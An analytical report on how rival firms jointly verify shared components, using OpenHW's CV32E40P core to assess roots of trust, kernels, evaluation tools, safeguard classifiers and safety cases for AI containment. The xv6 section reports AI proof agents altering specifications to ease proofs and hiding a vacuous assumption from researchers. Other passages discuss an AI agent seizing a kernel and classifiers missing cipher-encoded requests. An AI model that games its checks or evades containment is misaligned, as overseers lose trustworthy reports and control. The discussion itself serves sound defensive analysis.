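| Contributor | Contribution to version 1 |
|---|---|
| PULP Platform | The original RI5CY design |
| Silicon Labs | Engineers, including a co-chair of the verification group |
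| EM Microelectronic | Two engineers |
| Imperas | The reference model and an engineer |
| OneSpin | The formal tool and help with the formal plan |
| Metrics Technologies | Cloud-based simulation and an engineer |
| OpenHW | Thompson, who worked on verification full-time as a member of its staff |

Imperas, OneSpin and Metrics all sell verification products. McDermott of Imperas argues that RISC-V moves the job of verifying processors from a few specialist suppliers to everyone who designs a chip, and that this work is becoming a market of its own. A tool company has a reason to donate to a free core because every company that adopts or modifies the core is a possible customer. Silicon Labs is a chipmaker, so it probably wanted a good core to use.

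Donated labour can be slow. Three and a half years passed between the two freezes, and Graham and colleagues list "limited tool and human resources" among the difficulties of version 2. Dolphin Design, which joined OpenHW to continue developing the core and restore instructions that the members had removed from version 1, did much of the work on version 2.

### The closed reference model

The reference model is the weakest part of this arrangement. Step-and-compare can only be as accurate as the model, yet Richmond and colleagues say that the Imperas model "exists as a binary object". Engineers can run programs on it and see the results, but they can't read its source code. If Imperas misread the specification in the same way as the core's designers, the model and the core would agree and the test would pass.

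The formal work reduces this risk because its assertions come from a separate description of the instruction set. A misreading would escape notice only if it appeared there too. But OneSpin's tool was also a commercial product, so members who distrust closed software would have to trust two vendors.

Members could have used an open model. OpenHW Group's *CORE-V-VERIF Quick Start Guide* lists two, Spike and Whisper, and in November 2022 it included an invitation to connect another to the test environment. For version 2, OpenHW adopted a published interface between the core, the testbench and the model, which should make the model easier to replace.

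Open models have faults and gaps too. Jia and colleagues found that Spike and another open model, NEMU, treat certain performance counters as always zero. The specification allows this, but the models then can't show what should happen when a counter overflows. In XiangShan, a Chinese open-source processor, an overflow could fail to trigger the required interrupt, and comparison with NEMU would never have revealed it. XiangShan's test software also copies the relevant bit from the processor into the model, which makes a mismatch impossible. Jia and colleagues could read the models' code to find out why the comparison failed, whereas with a binary they would have had to guess from its behaviour.

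### What an adopter can check

Richmond and colleagues wanted adopters to have the test environment, not just a report, so they could do their own due diligence. A company's budget limits how much it can check.

The verification plans are public and free to read. Thompson (2024), in *Remove CV32E40P v1.0.0 TRL-5 report*, moved the version 1 checklists and coverage reports to OpenHW's programs repository. TRL-5 is OpenHW's label for a core that has completed its verification plan. These documents show what the team planned to test, which gaps remained and which of those gaps the team waived.

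A company can also run a simple testbench with free software. It compiles the core and runs a short program that prints the core's identity and features. According to OpenHW Group's *Introduction*, this testbench can't fully verify a core and mainly helps software developers who want to try out programs.

Repeating the real tests requires a commercial simulator and, for version 1, the Imperas model. A company can download OpenHW Group's verification environment, *core-v-verif*, exactly as it stood at the freeze. It can switch the model off with one setting, but OpenHW warns that without a comparison a simulation's result is "mostly vacuous". Imperas announced a free simulator for OpenHW's cores on the Eclipse Foundation's news site, but the full environment was still using a commercial version in late 2022. Scripts for rarely used simulators may not work, since OpenHW expects them to decay.

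OneSpin says that a company that adds custom instructions or optimisations to the core must completely re-verify it. OneSpin sells the tools for this, but its advice follows from OpenHW's own rules, because a freeze covers only the configuration that the members tested.

So a large chipmaker can repeat nearly everything, while a start-up can read all the evidence but would struggle to reproduce it.

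### Is it "industrial grade"?

When OpenHW froze the design of the CV32E40P core, it called the process "state-of-the-art" and said the core matched the quality of established commercial products (Design & Reuse, *CORE-v CVE4 RTL Freeze Milestone Achieved*, 2020). OneSpin went further and wrote of "bug-free delivery".

The claim about process is well supported. The members had a written plan and used the most common commercial methodology for simulation, with random tests, a reference model, coverage measures and formal proofs, and they published the results. Outsiders can't easily test the claim about quality, because commercial suppliers seldom publish comparable records of their faults. *GoldenFuzz* (2025) does, however, report two previously unknown vulnerabilities in a commercial core, the BA51-H, and five in open-source cores.

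The claim also covers only part of the design. The members froze version 1 with the floating-point unit and the PULP team's special instructions switched off, and with a single performance counter. Those features stayed in the source code as unverified options. All 30 issues that formal verification found in version 2, including the manual errors, concerned these features. Later changes probably introduced some of the issues, but a company that had switched the features on in version 1 would still have been using a part of the design that nobody had signed off.

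The part that the members did freeze has a good record. Version 2 required them to verify 120 existing instructions again, and the formal work found no new fault in the core's original configuration. The main unresolved issue is a possible design bug that a user asked about in the OpenHW Group's public issue list on 29 January 2021, seven weeks after the freeze. The question was still open when the team was preparing to freeze version 2. In Eclipse Foundation's *Adding CV32E40Pv2 Design issues list* (2025), an engineer reasoned that the tests had fully covered the relevant module, so the problem either affected only speed or wasn't valid, and he asked for help in deciding. He may have been right, but full coverage shows only that the tests exercised the code, not that the code always behaved correctly.

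Outside researchers have studied CVA6, a larger OpenHW core that can run Linux, far more. They mostly use fuzzing, which means running huge numbers of automatically generated programs on a processor and looking for wrong behaviour. Most fuzzers also compare the processor's behaviour with that of a reference model, and many use coverage to aim new programs at parts of the design that earlier ones missed.

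Kande and colleagues tested four open-source processors, including Ariane, the design from which CVA6 derives. They found 11 bugs, eight of them new, in three of the processors. One of the Ariane bugs concerned FENCE.I, an instruction that a program issues after changing its own code in memory, so that the processor fetches the new code. *Fuzzerfly Effect* (2024) explains that the processor applied extra, incorrect conditions when recognising the instruction, so it could keep running old code even in a correctly written program. This would leave otherwise memory-safe software open to attack. *HyPFuzz* (2023) reported three new vulnerabilities in CVA6. Finding one took about a minute, and finding another took 70 minutes.

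Some of the larger bug totals in this literature combine several processors, so they aren't counts for CVA6. *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024) reports 37 new bugs in five RISC-V processors. Its test programs are built to end whenever the processor runs them correctly, so a program that never ends reveals a fault. Vumetric's *Hot fuzz* (2023) lists six tested processors, including CVA6. The 14 new bugs in *SymbFuzz* (2025) are spread over CVA6 and three other designs.

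These results don't refute the claims about the CV32E40P, because CVA6 hadn't gone through the same verification. OpenHW described CVA6's main test environment as "in the early stages of development" in November 2022, after Kande and colleagues had published their findings. But the results show that a core's presence in OpenHW's repository is weak evidence of thorough verification. Adopters need to check whether a core has reached a freeze in the configuration they plan to use.

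Newer studies are still finding faults in CVA6. *GoldenFuzz* describes three, two in the settings for the order in which the processor stores bytes and one in the handling of timer interrupts. Jia and colleagues examined a version from January 2026 with a language model instead of a fuzzer. The model extracted 2,400 relevant rules from the official RISC-V specifications, searched CVA6's code for the lines that implement each rule and looked for violations. It then reviewed its findings, and two of the researchers checked them by hand. One run found 16 bugs in CVA6, 12 of them new, and another found 35, 15 of them new. The runs may overlap, but the paper's totals imply at least 46 distinct bugs, at least 24 of them new. The developers of CVA6 and XiangShan have together fixed or confirmed 30 of the 42 new bugs in the two processors, so most of the new findings don't rest on the researchers'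 judgement alone.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues ran a leading fuzzer on the same version of CVA6 for 24 hours. It generated 320,384 programs and found none of the new bugs. Across the two processors, it did find four known bugs that the language model had missed, so neither method replaces the other. In *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) automatically planted bugs in processors to test how well fuzzers find them, and concluded that researchers urgently need to reassess current approaches. A fuzzer's failure to find bugs is therefore weak evidence that a core is sound.

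The language model's two runs on CVA6 cost less than $460 in total. OpenHW could afford to repeat them before every release, but the source code is public, so an attacker could run them too. The members would also have to supply engineers to check the model's final findings, since about a quarter of those on CVA6 were wrong.

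## Which AI safety components can be verified this way?

OpenHW's members could verify the CV32E40P core because it met four conditions:

1. It had a written specification, the RISC-V manual.
2. The members had a reference model to compare it with.
3. The design held still after the freeze.
4. The members could tell when testing was complete, because they measured coverage against a plan.

Most AI safety components fail at least one of these conditions. Rivals could still share them, but they could promise users less.

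### Roots of trust

Members could verify a root of trust much as OpenHW verified its core. The root of trust's start-up check is easy to specify, and public standards define the cryptography and include worked examples, so engineers can check a new circuit against known answers. The circuit cannot change after manufacture. The block is also small, so formal tools are more likely to cover every state than they are with a full processor.

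This verification covers only the circuit's logic. Even if the logic is flawless, an attacker with physical access might make the chip skip a check by disturbing its power supply, or work out a key from its power use. A factory could also build something other than the approved design. Developers could rely on the repository for the design, but each would have to check its own chips.

### Containment software and the seL4 kernel

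Containment software is bigger and changes more often, so members would do best to start with the kernel, the core of the operating system. It controls which memory and devices each program may use. An AI agent that took over the kernel could switch off most other restrictions on the machine.

seL4 is the best-known kernel with a formal proof. It is a microkernel, which does only the work that needs full control of the machine and leaves the rest, such as most device drivers, to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that the C code does what an abstract specification requires and nothing more. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically, checked it. According to seL4's summary of its proofs, later work covers the compiled machine code on some platforms. It also shows that programs can't change one another's data, interfere with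 one another's resources or learn one another's secrets without permission.

A proof covers every possible input, so nobody has to decide when to stop testing, but it takes a lot of labor. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the original effort at about 20 person-years, with over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C.

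The developers report no functional defect in the verified code since 2009. The count is their own, but they also report defects in unverified parts, including the multicore version and the support for virtual machines on Intel chips, which makes the claim more credible.

The proofs depend on several assumptions, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct.
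- The hardware works as described, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For secrecy, the proof ignores timing channels, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

AI developers would run into most of these limits because their servers have many cores and their AI chips read and write memory directly. *The seL4 verification project*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind much of this work, lists multicore and timing protection among the proofs still under way. The Australian research centre NICTA (2013) excluded timing channels when it presented the information-flow theorem. In 2026, speakers at seL4's annual summit described the timing proof as unfinished and one multicore design as a prototype. A frontier developer that adopted seL4 today would probably have to run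 it in a configuration that nobody has fully proved.

Even with a complete proof of the kernel, the developer would still set the agent's permissions. An agent with a valid password and an open network connection can do harm without breaking the kernel's rules. Anjana Rajan, a former White House official, wrote more generally in a keynote abstract for the summit that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". Members would have to test the firewall, the permissions and the tools around the kernel by trying to escape, and a failed escape attempt is much weaker evidence than a proof.

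### Are AI-written proofs cutting the cost?

Early attempts with language models did poorly. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier result was GPT-4's, which proved 27.06% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. The paper's own model, which is small enough to run on a company's own machines, proved 51.67% of a different set of 660 theorems. A system by He and colleagues proved 77.6% of another set. Its small model proposes one step at a time, while conventional tools repair bad steps and discard dead ends.

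These rates overstate the system's ability because many seL4 theorems have short proofs. The system proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs run to more than ten lines. He and colleagues also estimate that it would save experts 71.1% of their effort. They simulated this by giving the system the opening of an existing human proof and measuring how often it could finish, but an expert working on a new theorem doesn't know which opening is right.

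Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report a much larger result in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Their main theorem covers the whole machine. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a listed set of errors, even if several cores run at once.

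| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 10,000 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | Over 100,000 lines at first | About 1.6 million lines, including 0.3 million that tools generated |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two authors and many AI agents |
| Boot and assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Several cores | Proof under way | Proved |
| Information leaks between programs | Proved on some platforms, except timing channels | Not covered |

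The comparison somewhat favors xv6, because the seL4 team had to invent much of its method and Kaashoek already knew xv6 well from helping to write it. Even so, two people working on all 102 days would have spent less than one person-year. The Claude subscriptions cost under $3,000, not counting salaries or rented computers.

AI also makes it easier to keep a proof up to date. Any change to xv6's source moves addresses in the compiled kernel and breaks proofs throughout the project. Across 25 such updates, the agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proofs, and 12.2 hours at worst. The members could therefore change their containment software and have a new proof within a week, whereas a processor design has to stay fixed for years.

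Another advantage of a proof is that rivals don't have to trust whoever wrote it. A competitor's test report might leave out failures, but any member could recheck the whole xv6 proof in about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Members would still have to read the statement of what was proved. For the main theorem, that statement and its supporting definitions come to 4,627 lines, on top of a 21,000-line description of the processor.

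That reading is essential because the agents sometimes made mistakes. Early on, they would change a function's specification to make its proof easier. One altered xv6 and added an unproved assumption that hid a bug it hadn't noticed. At one point the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

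The reference can also be wrong. The work exposed a bug in the official RISC-V model, which its developers confirmed, and ten bugs in the xv6 kernel. One of the kernel bugs was a missing FENCE.I, the instruction that the Ariane processor didn't always recognise. Adding it helps only if the processor executes it correctly, so a proof about software doesn't remove the need to verify the hardware.

### Evaluation tools

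Members could verify much of the software in an evaluation tool. They could specify that the same answers must always receive the same score, have two teams write scoring programs separately, and compare their scores on thousands of stored answers. After the break-ins during tests in 2026, they would also want to check that a simulated network has no route to the real internet.

Evaluation questions are harder to verify because evaluators have no reference for a model's true ability. If a model solves only 20% of the hacking exercises, it may be bad at hacking, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools and too little time. The set of questions also changes, because members must replace any that leak. Members could run old and new questions on the same older models to see whether the scores are comparable, but a repository could still certify only that a specific version of the questions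 was run on a specific model with the stated settings.

### Safeguard classifiers

Without a precise specification of "dangerous", members would have to measure how often a classifier misses an input from an agreed collection.

Suppose the classifier misses a fraction *p* of dangerous inputs. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

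(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

After *n* tests without a miss, the members can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 tests without a miss. If one test is a miss, they need about 474,000 in total.

Running 300,000 inputs through a classifier is easy, but finding that many independent examples is hard, so rivals have good reason to pool them. Rewording existing examples doesn't help much. If the members made 1,000 versions of each of 300 requests, and all versions of a request passed or failed together, they would in effect have 300 tests and could claim only a miss rate below 1 in 100. They would also have to measure false alarms, because a classifier could avoid all misses by blocking everything.

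The calculation also assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs, which is false when an attacker chooses them. If the classifier misses every request written in a certain cipher, and such requests make up one in ten million of the inputs from which members draw their tests, a test with 300,000 inputs has about a 3% chance of including even one. The classifier would probably pass, and the certified rate would be correct for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who discovered the cipher would succeed every time. More random tests would help little, so members could instead hire skilled attackers and report how long the attackers tried and what they found, although this would not measure how often the next attacker would succeed.

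Each test result applies only to the exact version of the classifier that was tested, so a developer that retrained every week would need 15.6 million tests a year without a miss to keep the same claim. It couldn't simply reuse the old examples, because engineers would have trained the new version on the ones the old version missed. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests without a miss. If a developer tried 20 independent versions of such a classifier, there is a 64% chance that at least one would pass. Members would therefore have to record every attempt, including the failures.

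### The model itself, and safety cases

The model meets none of the four conditions well. Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but two teams could read the same description and disagree about whether an answer follows it. Another model can't serve as a reference, because two different answers may both be acceptable. The weights don't change between releases, but a new tool or new instructions can change what the model does. No one can list all the situations a general-purpose model might face.

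Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to struggle with such networks, partly because engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for modest software. The xv6 proof weakens that reason. The lack of a specification is the bigger obstacle, since making proofs easier doesn't help if nobody can state what to prove.

Safety cases are the main alternative where there is no specification. British nuclear regulation introduced them in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. A safety case usually starts with a claim, such as that the system won't lead to a catastrophe. It then lists the events that could make the claim false, such as the model helping someone to build a biological weapon, explains why particular controls reduce each risk enough, and gives evidence for each control.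 A kernel proof, a classifier's miss rate and a test record can all support the same case, and a reader can see which part of the argument depends on the weakest evidence.

Critics doubt that safety cases improve safety in practice. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that they worsen developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has produced one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads British military practice, in which engineers keep reassessing a system until they retire it.

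However, Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write the safety case at release and argue that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers rely on decisions made throughout the design, and testing is only one part of their argument. A safety case written late can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving what the company had already decided to do.

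Critics of safety cases have a point, because the company that writes the case usually wants to release the model. A shared body could have engineers from rival companies look for flaws in the case. They would have the necessary skill, but they might also want to delay a competitor, so the body would need a rule about whose objections count. Members could also share templates, as the UK's AI Security Institute has begun to do. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning these into fixed rules, since a safety case should fit one system in one setting.

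### What a repository could certify

| Component | What members could certify | What would end the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Correctness of the design | A change to the frozen design |
| Kernel | Correctness, under published assumptions | A code change without a new proof, or hardware that breaks an assumption |
| Other containment software | That the listed escape attempts failed | A new version or a new attack technique |
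| Evaluation tools | Correct scoring, and that the test ran as described | A software change, or a leak of the questions |
| Safeguard classifier | Its rates of misses and false alarms on a described set of inputs | Retraining, or a change in the inputs it receives |
| The model | That named tests ran as described on that exact model | New weights, tools or instructions |

If an AI repository issues a logo, as OpenHW does, it shouldn't use the same one for all six rows, because a customer could mistake a record of tests for a proof. Printing the certified claim and its expiry conditions on each certificate would be safer. Lawmakers have also started to distinguish between kinds of evidence. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation told the seL4 summit that the drafters of a European standard for operating systems had accepted her proposals to add formal verification. Without those changes, the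 maker of a formally verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The standard is not yet final.

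## What do AI developers already build together?

Rival companies already build two roots of trust together, Caliptra and OpenTitan. Both projects have public code and a committee of members, much like OpenHW's processor cores. Most of the companies involved design chips or operate data centres, and Google is the only frontier developer with a vote on both projects. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have a vote on either, although their models run in the kind of data centre that Caliptra's founders want to protect. The shared projects they have joined cover software, tests and advice, where a failure usually does less damage.

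### Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022. AMD and Nvidia sell competing processors, and Google and Microsoft sell competing cloud services. They wanted every chip in a data centre, whoever made it, to use the same method to prove what it is and what code it runs. According to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, they wanted this because a single design lets companies concentrate their security work instead of spreading it over many designs.

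Two organisations host Caliptra. The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which companies share designs for data-centre equipment, publishes the major versions of the specification. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation consortium for open chip design, has looked after the code since announcing the project's arrival in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip, such as a processor or a storage controller. At start-up it works as follows:

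1. Caliptra and the chip's own security controller start at the same time. Caliptra checks its own firmware, the software built into the device, and computes its fingerprint.
2. It combines that fingerprint with a secret unique to the chip to create an identity key. If someone alters the firmware, the key changes too.
3. The security controller fingerprints the code and settings that the rest of the chip loads, and sends the fingerprints to Caliptra.
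4. When the data centre's control software requests a report, Caliptra signs the fingerprints. The control software compares them with an approved list and can refuse to give the machine any work.

An AI developer could encrypt its model weights and release the key only to machines whose reports matched the list.

Caliptra's core records what the chip loaded, but other parts must stop or repair a bad boot. It also relies on the security controller for accurate fingerprints, so it would presumably sign false ones if an attacker took over the controller. In the specification, the CHIPS Alliance (2025) says the partners found it hard to agree on a common core and deliberately kept the scope small.

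The scope has grown since then. Version 1.0 covered identity and measurement. Version 2.0 added an optional subsystem for updates and recovery, and version 2.1 added key management for encrypted storage drives, which Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. According to the CHIPS Alliance (2026), version 2.2 will add a USB connection. Bryankel counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the subsystem, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. Each addition makes sense to the companies that asked for it, but the subsystem is probably too big for anyone to prove correct in every state, and every new connection gives attackers another way in.

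### Four votes

Anyone may use Caliptra under the Apache 2.0 licence, attend its meetings and contribute code after signing a licence agreement. But according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so it takes two founders to block a change. The committee also decides how the project is governed and who may use its name.

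Paying for a higher membership tier doesn't secure a seat on this committee. The CHIPS Alliance's list of speakers for an October 2026 OCP conference shows AMD, Google and Microsoft as platinum members, Marvell as a gold member and Nvidia as a silver member. Nvidia has a vote because it is a founder, while Marvell has none, although its engineers also work on Caliptra. An AI developer that waited to see whether a shared body succeeded could likewise end up contributing without a vote.

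The founders can't stop anyone from changing a copy of the design, but they control the Caliptra name. The specification calls for adopters to use the code unmodified. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* adds that a product must complete a trademark audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra. Keysight sells these audits, so it has an interest in the rule, but the rule is consistent with the committee's control of the trademark.

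The evidence that Caliptra is in use consists mostly of commitments to include it in products. The specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as products that will include it. It lists none from Nvidia, whose processors many AI developers use to train models. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" without naming a product. The design has strong backers, but an AI developer can't assume that the machines it rents contain it.

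Caliptra's firmware is easier to repair than its circuit. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* confirms that runtime firmware from version 1.2 works on version 1.0 hardware, but a fault in the circuit or in the code in its read-only memory would remain in every chip already sold.

### What outside reviewers found in Caliptra

The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's firmware in 2023 and found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before publication. Several of the serious ones were in the part that creates identities on behalf of other components in the chip. The firmware was unfinished at the time, and version 1.0 came out the next February. Even so, the outside team found many flaws in a project whose founders include some of the world's most experienced chip designers.

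Caliptra's code was open, but the newest draft of a standard it follows was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group, another industry body. NCC Group (2023) therefore had to review the code against an older version of the standard.

NCC Group did the work under an OCP programme called SAFE, in which approved firms examine a product, report the flaws to its maker and test the fixes. According to NCC Group, nothing from the review is published unless the maker requests it, though a maker that wants OCP's endorsement must publish a short report. A bad review can therefore stay secret, and customers can't conclude anything from a missing report.

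Microsoft also describes checks on every release. The founders' engineers follow a peer-reviewed plan, and the project publishes its tests and coverage reports. This is close to OpenHW's process, except that independent companies carry out the formal verification. The companies that wrote the design still do most of its validation.

### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is older and has got further into products. Google has worked on it for seven years, and the non-profit lowRISC, founded at the University of Cambridge in 2014, maintains it. Its two forms are Earl Grey, a separate security chip, and Darjeeling, a block for use inside larger chips. lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026) reports that both are in commercial devices.

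The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first Earl Grey chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks containing it were on sale and that Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year.

OpenTitan's start-up check differs from Caliptra's because the chip refuses to run code that fails:

1. The chip runs a program fixed in its read-only memory.
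2. That program checks the digital signature on the next one. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so a program that someone has altered fails the check.
3. The second program checks the owner's software in the same way before running it.

The signature method, SLH-DSA, should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Google also says that ownership of the chip can be transferred, so a buyer can control its own updates instead of waiting for someone else to sign them. That would suit a frontier developer that bought security chips from a rival's supplier.

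A separate chip is easier to bypass than a built-in one. Caliptra's designers warn that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can tamper with the wires connecting a separate chip to the rest of the machine. Data centres could use both kinds, with OpenTitan guarding the circuit board and Caliptra identifying each processor.

### Who decides at OpenTitan

OpenTitan sells membership in tiers. Gold members each get a seat on the Governing Board, which sets strategy, and on the Technical Committee, which decides on larger technical changes. Silver members get a seat only on the Technical Committee. Bronze members can join working groups, and not-for-profit organisations can join for free. lowRISC reserves the right to change what each tier receives.

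OpenTitan's Governing Board has four members, one each from Google, Nuvoton, lowRISC and the German security company Giesecke & Devrient. According to OpenTitan, a vote needs responses from 60% of the members and approval from 75% of those who respond. With four members, a proposal therefore needs at least three votes to pass.

The Technical Committee uses the same percentages, but its seats are less evenly divided. OpenTitan lists two people from lowRISC, two from Nuvoton and one from Google, while Giesecke & Devrient's seat is vacant. The Governing Board can add people with special expertise, so a company can have two. If all five vote, lowRISC and Nuvoton can together pass a change over Google's objection. Either of them can also block a change if its two people vote together, but Google, which has done so much of the work, can't do so alone. Rivals that let a board add experts would need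 to decide whether those experts should vote.

lowRISC has further powers. Under OpenTitan's *Technical Charter*, its board appoints a Project Director, who can approve or reject a technical proposal alone. Its board must also approve any change to the charter, and lowRISC owns the trademarks. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and license it to everyone.

The voting rules aren't quite consistent. The charter requires unanimity for most votes of the top committee, which it calls the Steering Committee. The committee's own terms, which call it the Governing Board, require 75% but name the charter as the definitive reference. This probably doesn't matter while the four partners get along, but a member that lost a vote three to one would have grounds to contest the result.

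OpenTitan is stricter than OpenHW about outside contributions. Its charter lets anyone participate, but lowRISC says it must be "very careful" about who contributes, because code owned by someone else could end up in the design. Most contributions therefore come from members and academics. Google counts more than 275 contributors since the public launch in 2019.

Members contribute fees and engineers' time. OpenTitan spends the fees on legal compliance and infrastructure first, then on community work, quality and publicity. New features come last, and the fees have never covered them so far, so companies that want features have to build them.

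Gold members who sign a secrecy agreement also learn of security flaws before a fix exists. This gives the companies with the most chips time to prepare, but a non-member may be selling the same design without knowing about the flaw. That arrangement would be hard to justify if the shared component protected dangerous AI models.

### Stages of verification

OpenTitan tracks each block of the chip on separate scales for design and verification. OpenTitan gives the verification scale these stages:

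- V0: engineers are still writing the plan and building the test environment.
- V1: tests are running, but the planned ones aren't all finished.
- V2: the planned tests are complete.
- V2S: engineers have also verified the countermeasures against attacks.
- V3: the remaining coverage gaps are closed and verification is complete.

The engineer who maintains a block proposes its promotion by editing a public file, and reviewers can object. The Technical Committee handles the last step, sign-off, and has the specification, code, tests and waivers reviewed again.

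The stages show outsiders how far along a block is in more detail than a single label such as "verified" would. At one milestone before production, lowRISC required only V1 of every block. The team settled the features first and left much of the verification and security hardening for later. Google now reports coverage above 90% for the individual blocks and for the whole Earl Grey design, with more than 40,000 tests running every night. An adopter would still need the detailed reports to learn which situations remain uncovered.

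OpenTitan's sign-off is looser than OpenHW's freeze in one respect. If someone finds a bug in a signed-off block, the block goes back into development under the same version number, and a new sign-off replaces the old one. Two chips could therefore both contain "version 1.0" of a block but have different circuits. To tell them apart, buyers need the identifier of the exact source files, which OpenTitan records at sign-off.

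Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has also attacked OpenTitan's finished chips in a laboratory. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes opening the chips with acid and precision milling, disturbing them with lasers and trying to extract keys from signals they give off. These tests address physical attacks that checking the circuit's logic can't cover. Caliptra's threat model, by contrast, excludes attacks that involve opening the chip.

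Fraunhofer's evaluation led to several hardening measures, but the institute's account doesn't list the problems behind them, so readers can't judge how serious the weaknesses were. The review was only partly independent of the designers. Fraunhofer did the evaluation in its own laboratory, but it cooperated with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and lowRISC supplied expertise and test software. The institute has since joined the project as a testing partner.

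The two roots of trust are also starting to share parts. Google says that engineers are adapting OpenTitan blocks for Caliptra, and lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have worked together on tests for Caliptra 2.2. Sharing blocks saves work and gives each block more reviewers. However, a data centre that uses both designs could have the same fault in both, and the second root of trust would not protect against it.

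### Software, tests and guidance

The Agentic AI Foundation has a membership that would suit a shared safety body. The Linux Foundation launched it in December 2025 with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its top-level members. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for giving coding agents instructions about a project.

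The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, but MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol, so paying for a board seat doesn't give a company control over those decisions. The maintainers hold their positions as individuals, like Eclipse's committers, and the lead maintainers can overrule the others.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is useful, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do. A company could follow the protocol fully and still give an agent access to its payroll.

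ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is closer to a safety component. Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and others launched the non-profit in February 2025, with over $27 million for its first four years. It offers free tools for detecting and reviewing harmful content. It also supports a community for users of open safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. This classifier checks whether a message breaks a written policy that the user supplies, so the user can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

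ROOST's partners didn't build the classifier together, however. OpenAI trained it and decides whether there will be another version. The classifier is an open version of a method OpenAI uses internally. Attackers can download it too, so it is better suited to ordinary moderation than to stopping a determined person who wants help with a weapon.

MLCommons, a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, offers a shared safety benchmark called AILuminate. First released in December 2024, it covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts and kept another 12,000 secret for official scores, so that developers couldn't train on them. Other AI models judge the answers.

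The secret prompts address the leak problem, but developers then have to trust MLCommons to choose them well. The number of prompts also limits what a good score can show. Even if a model gave no bad answers to 12,000 independent prompts and the judges made no mistakes, the result would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 4,000. That is useful for comparing chatbots, but it is little evidence about rare catastrophic failures.

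The Coalition for Secure AI, hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, mainly shares guidance on topics such as protecting the software supply chain and designing secure agents. It began in July 2024 with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as its leading sponsors, and Anthropic and OpenAI also joined then. Sponsors sit on its governing board, and a technical committee oversees the documents, which companies don't have to follow.

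In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect, software for evaluating AI models. Inspect has no members, and its licence lets anyone use and change it. An evaluator supplies tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a way to score the answers. Inspect can also run an agent's commands in an isolated environment called a sandbox, which makes Inspect part of the containment during a test.

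Anyone can suggest a change to Inspect, but the institute's maintainers decide whether to accept it, so no developer can outvote another or weaken the scoring software to make its own model look better. However, everyone depends on one government's budget and priorities. If the institute stopped maintaining Inspect, users could continue from a copy.

### The seven projects compared

The rows on software, tests and guidance give the arrangements at each project's launch or handover.

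| Project | What it shares | Who may join | Who votes | Who owns the result | Who pays | Who can refuse a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Root-of-trust design, firmware and tests | Anyone who signs the contributor agreement | The four founders | Open licence; the founders control the name | Founders, mainly in engineers' time | Any two founders |
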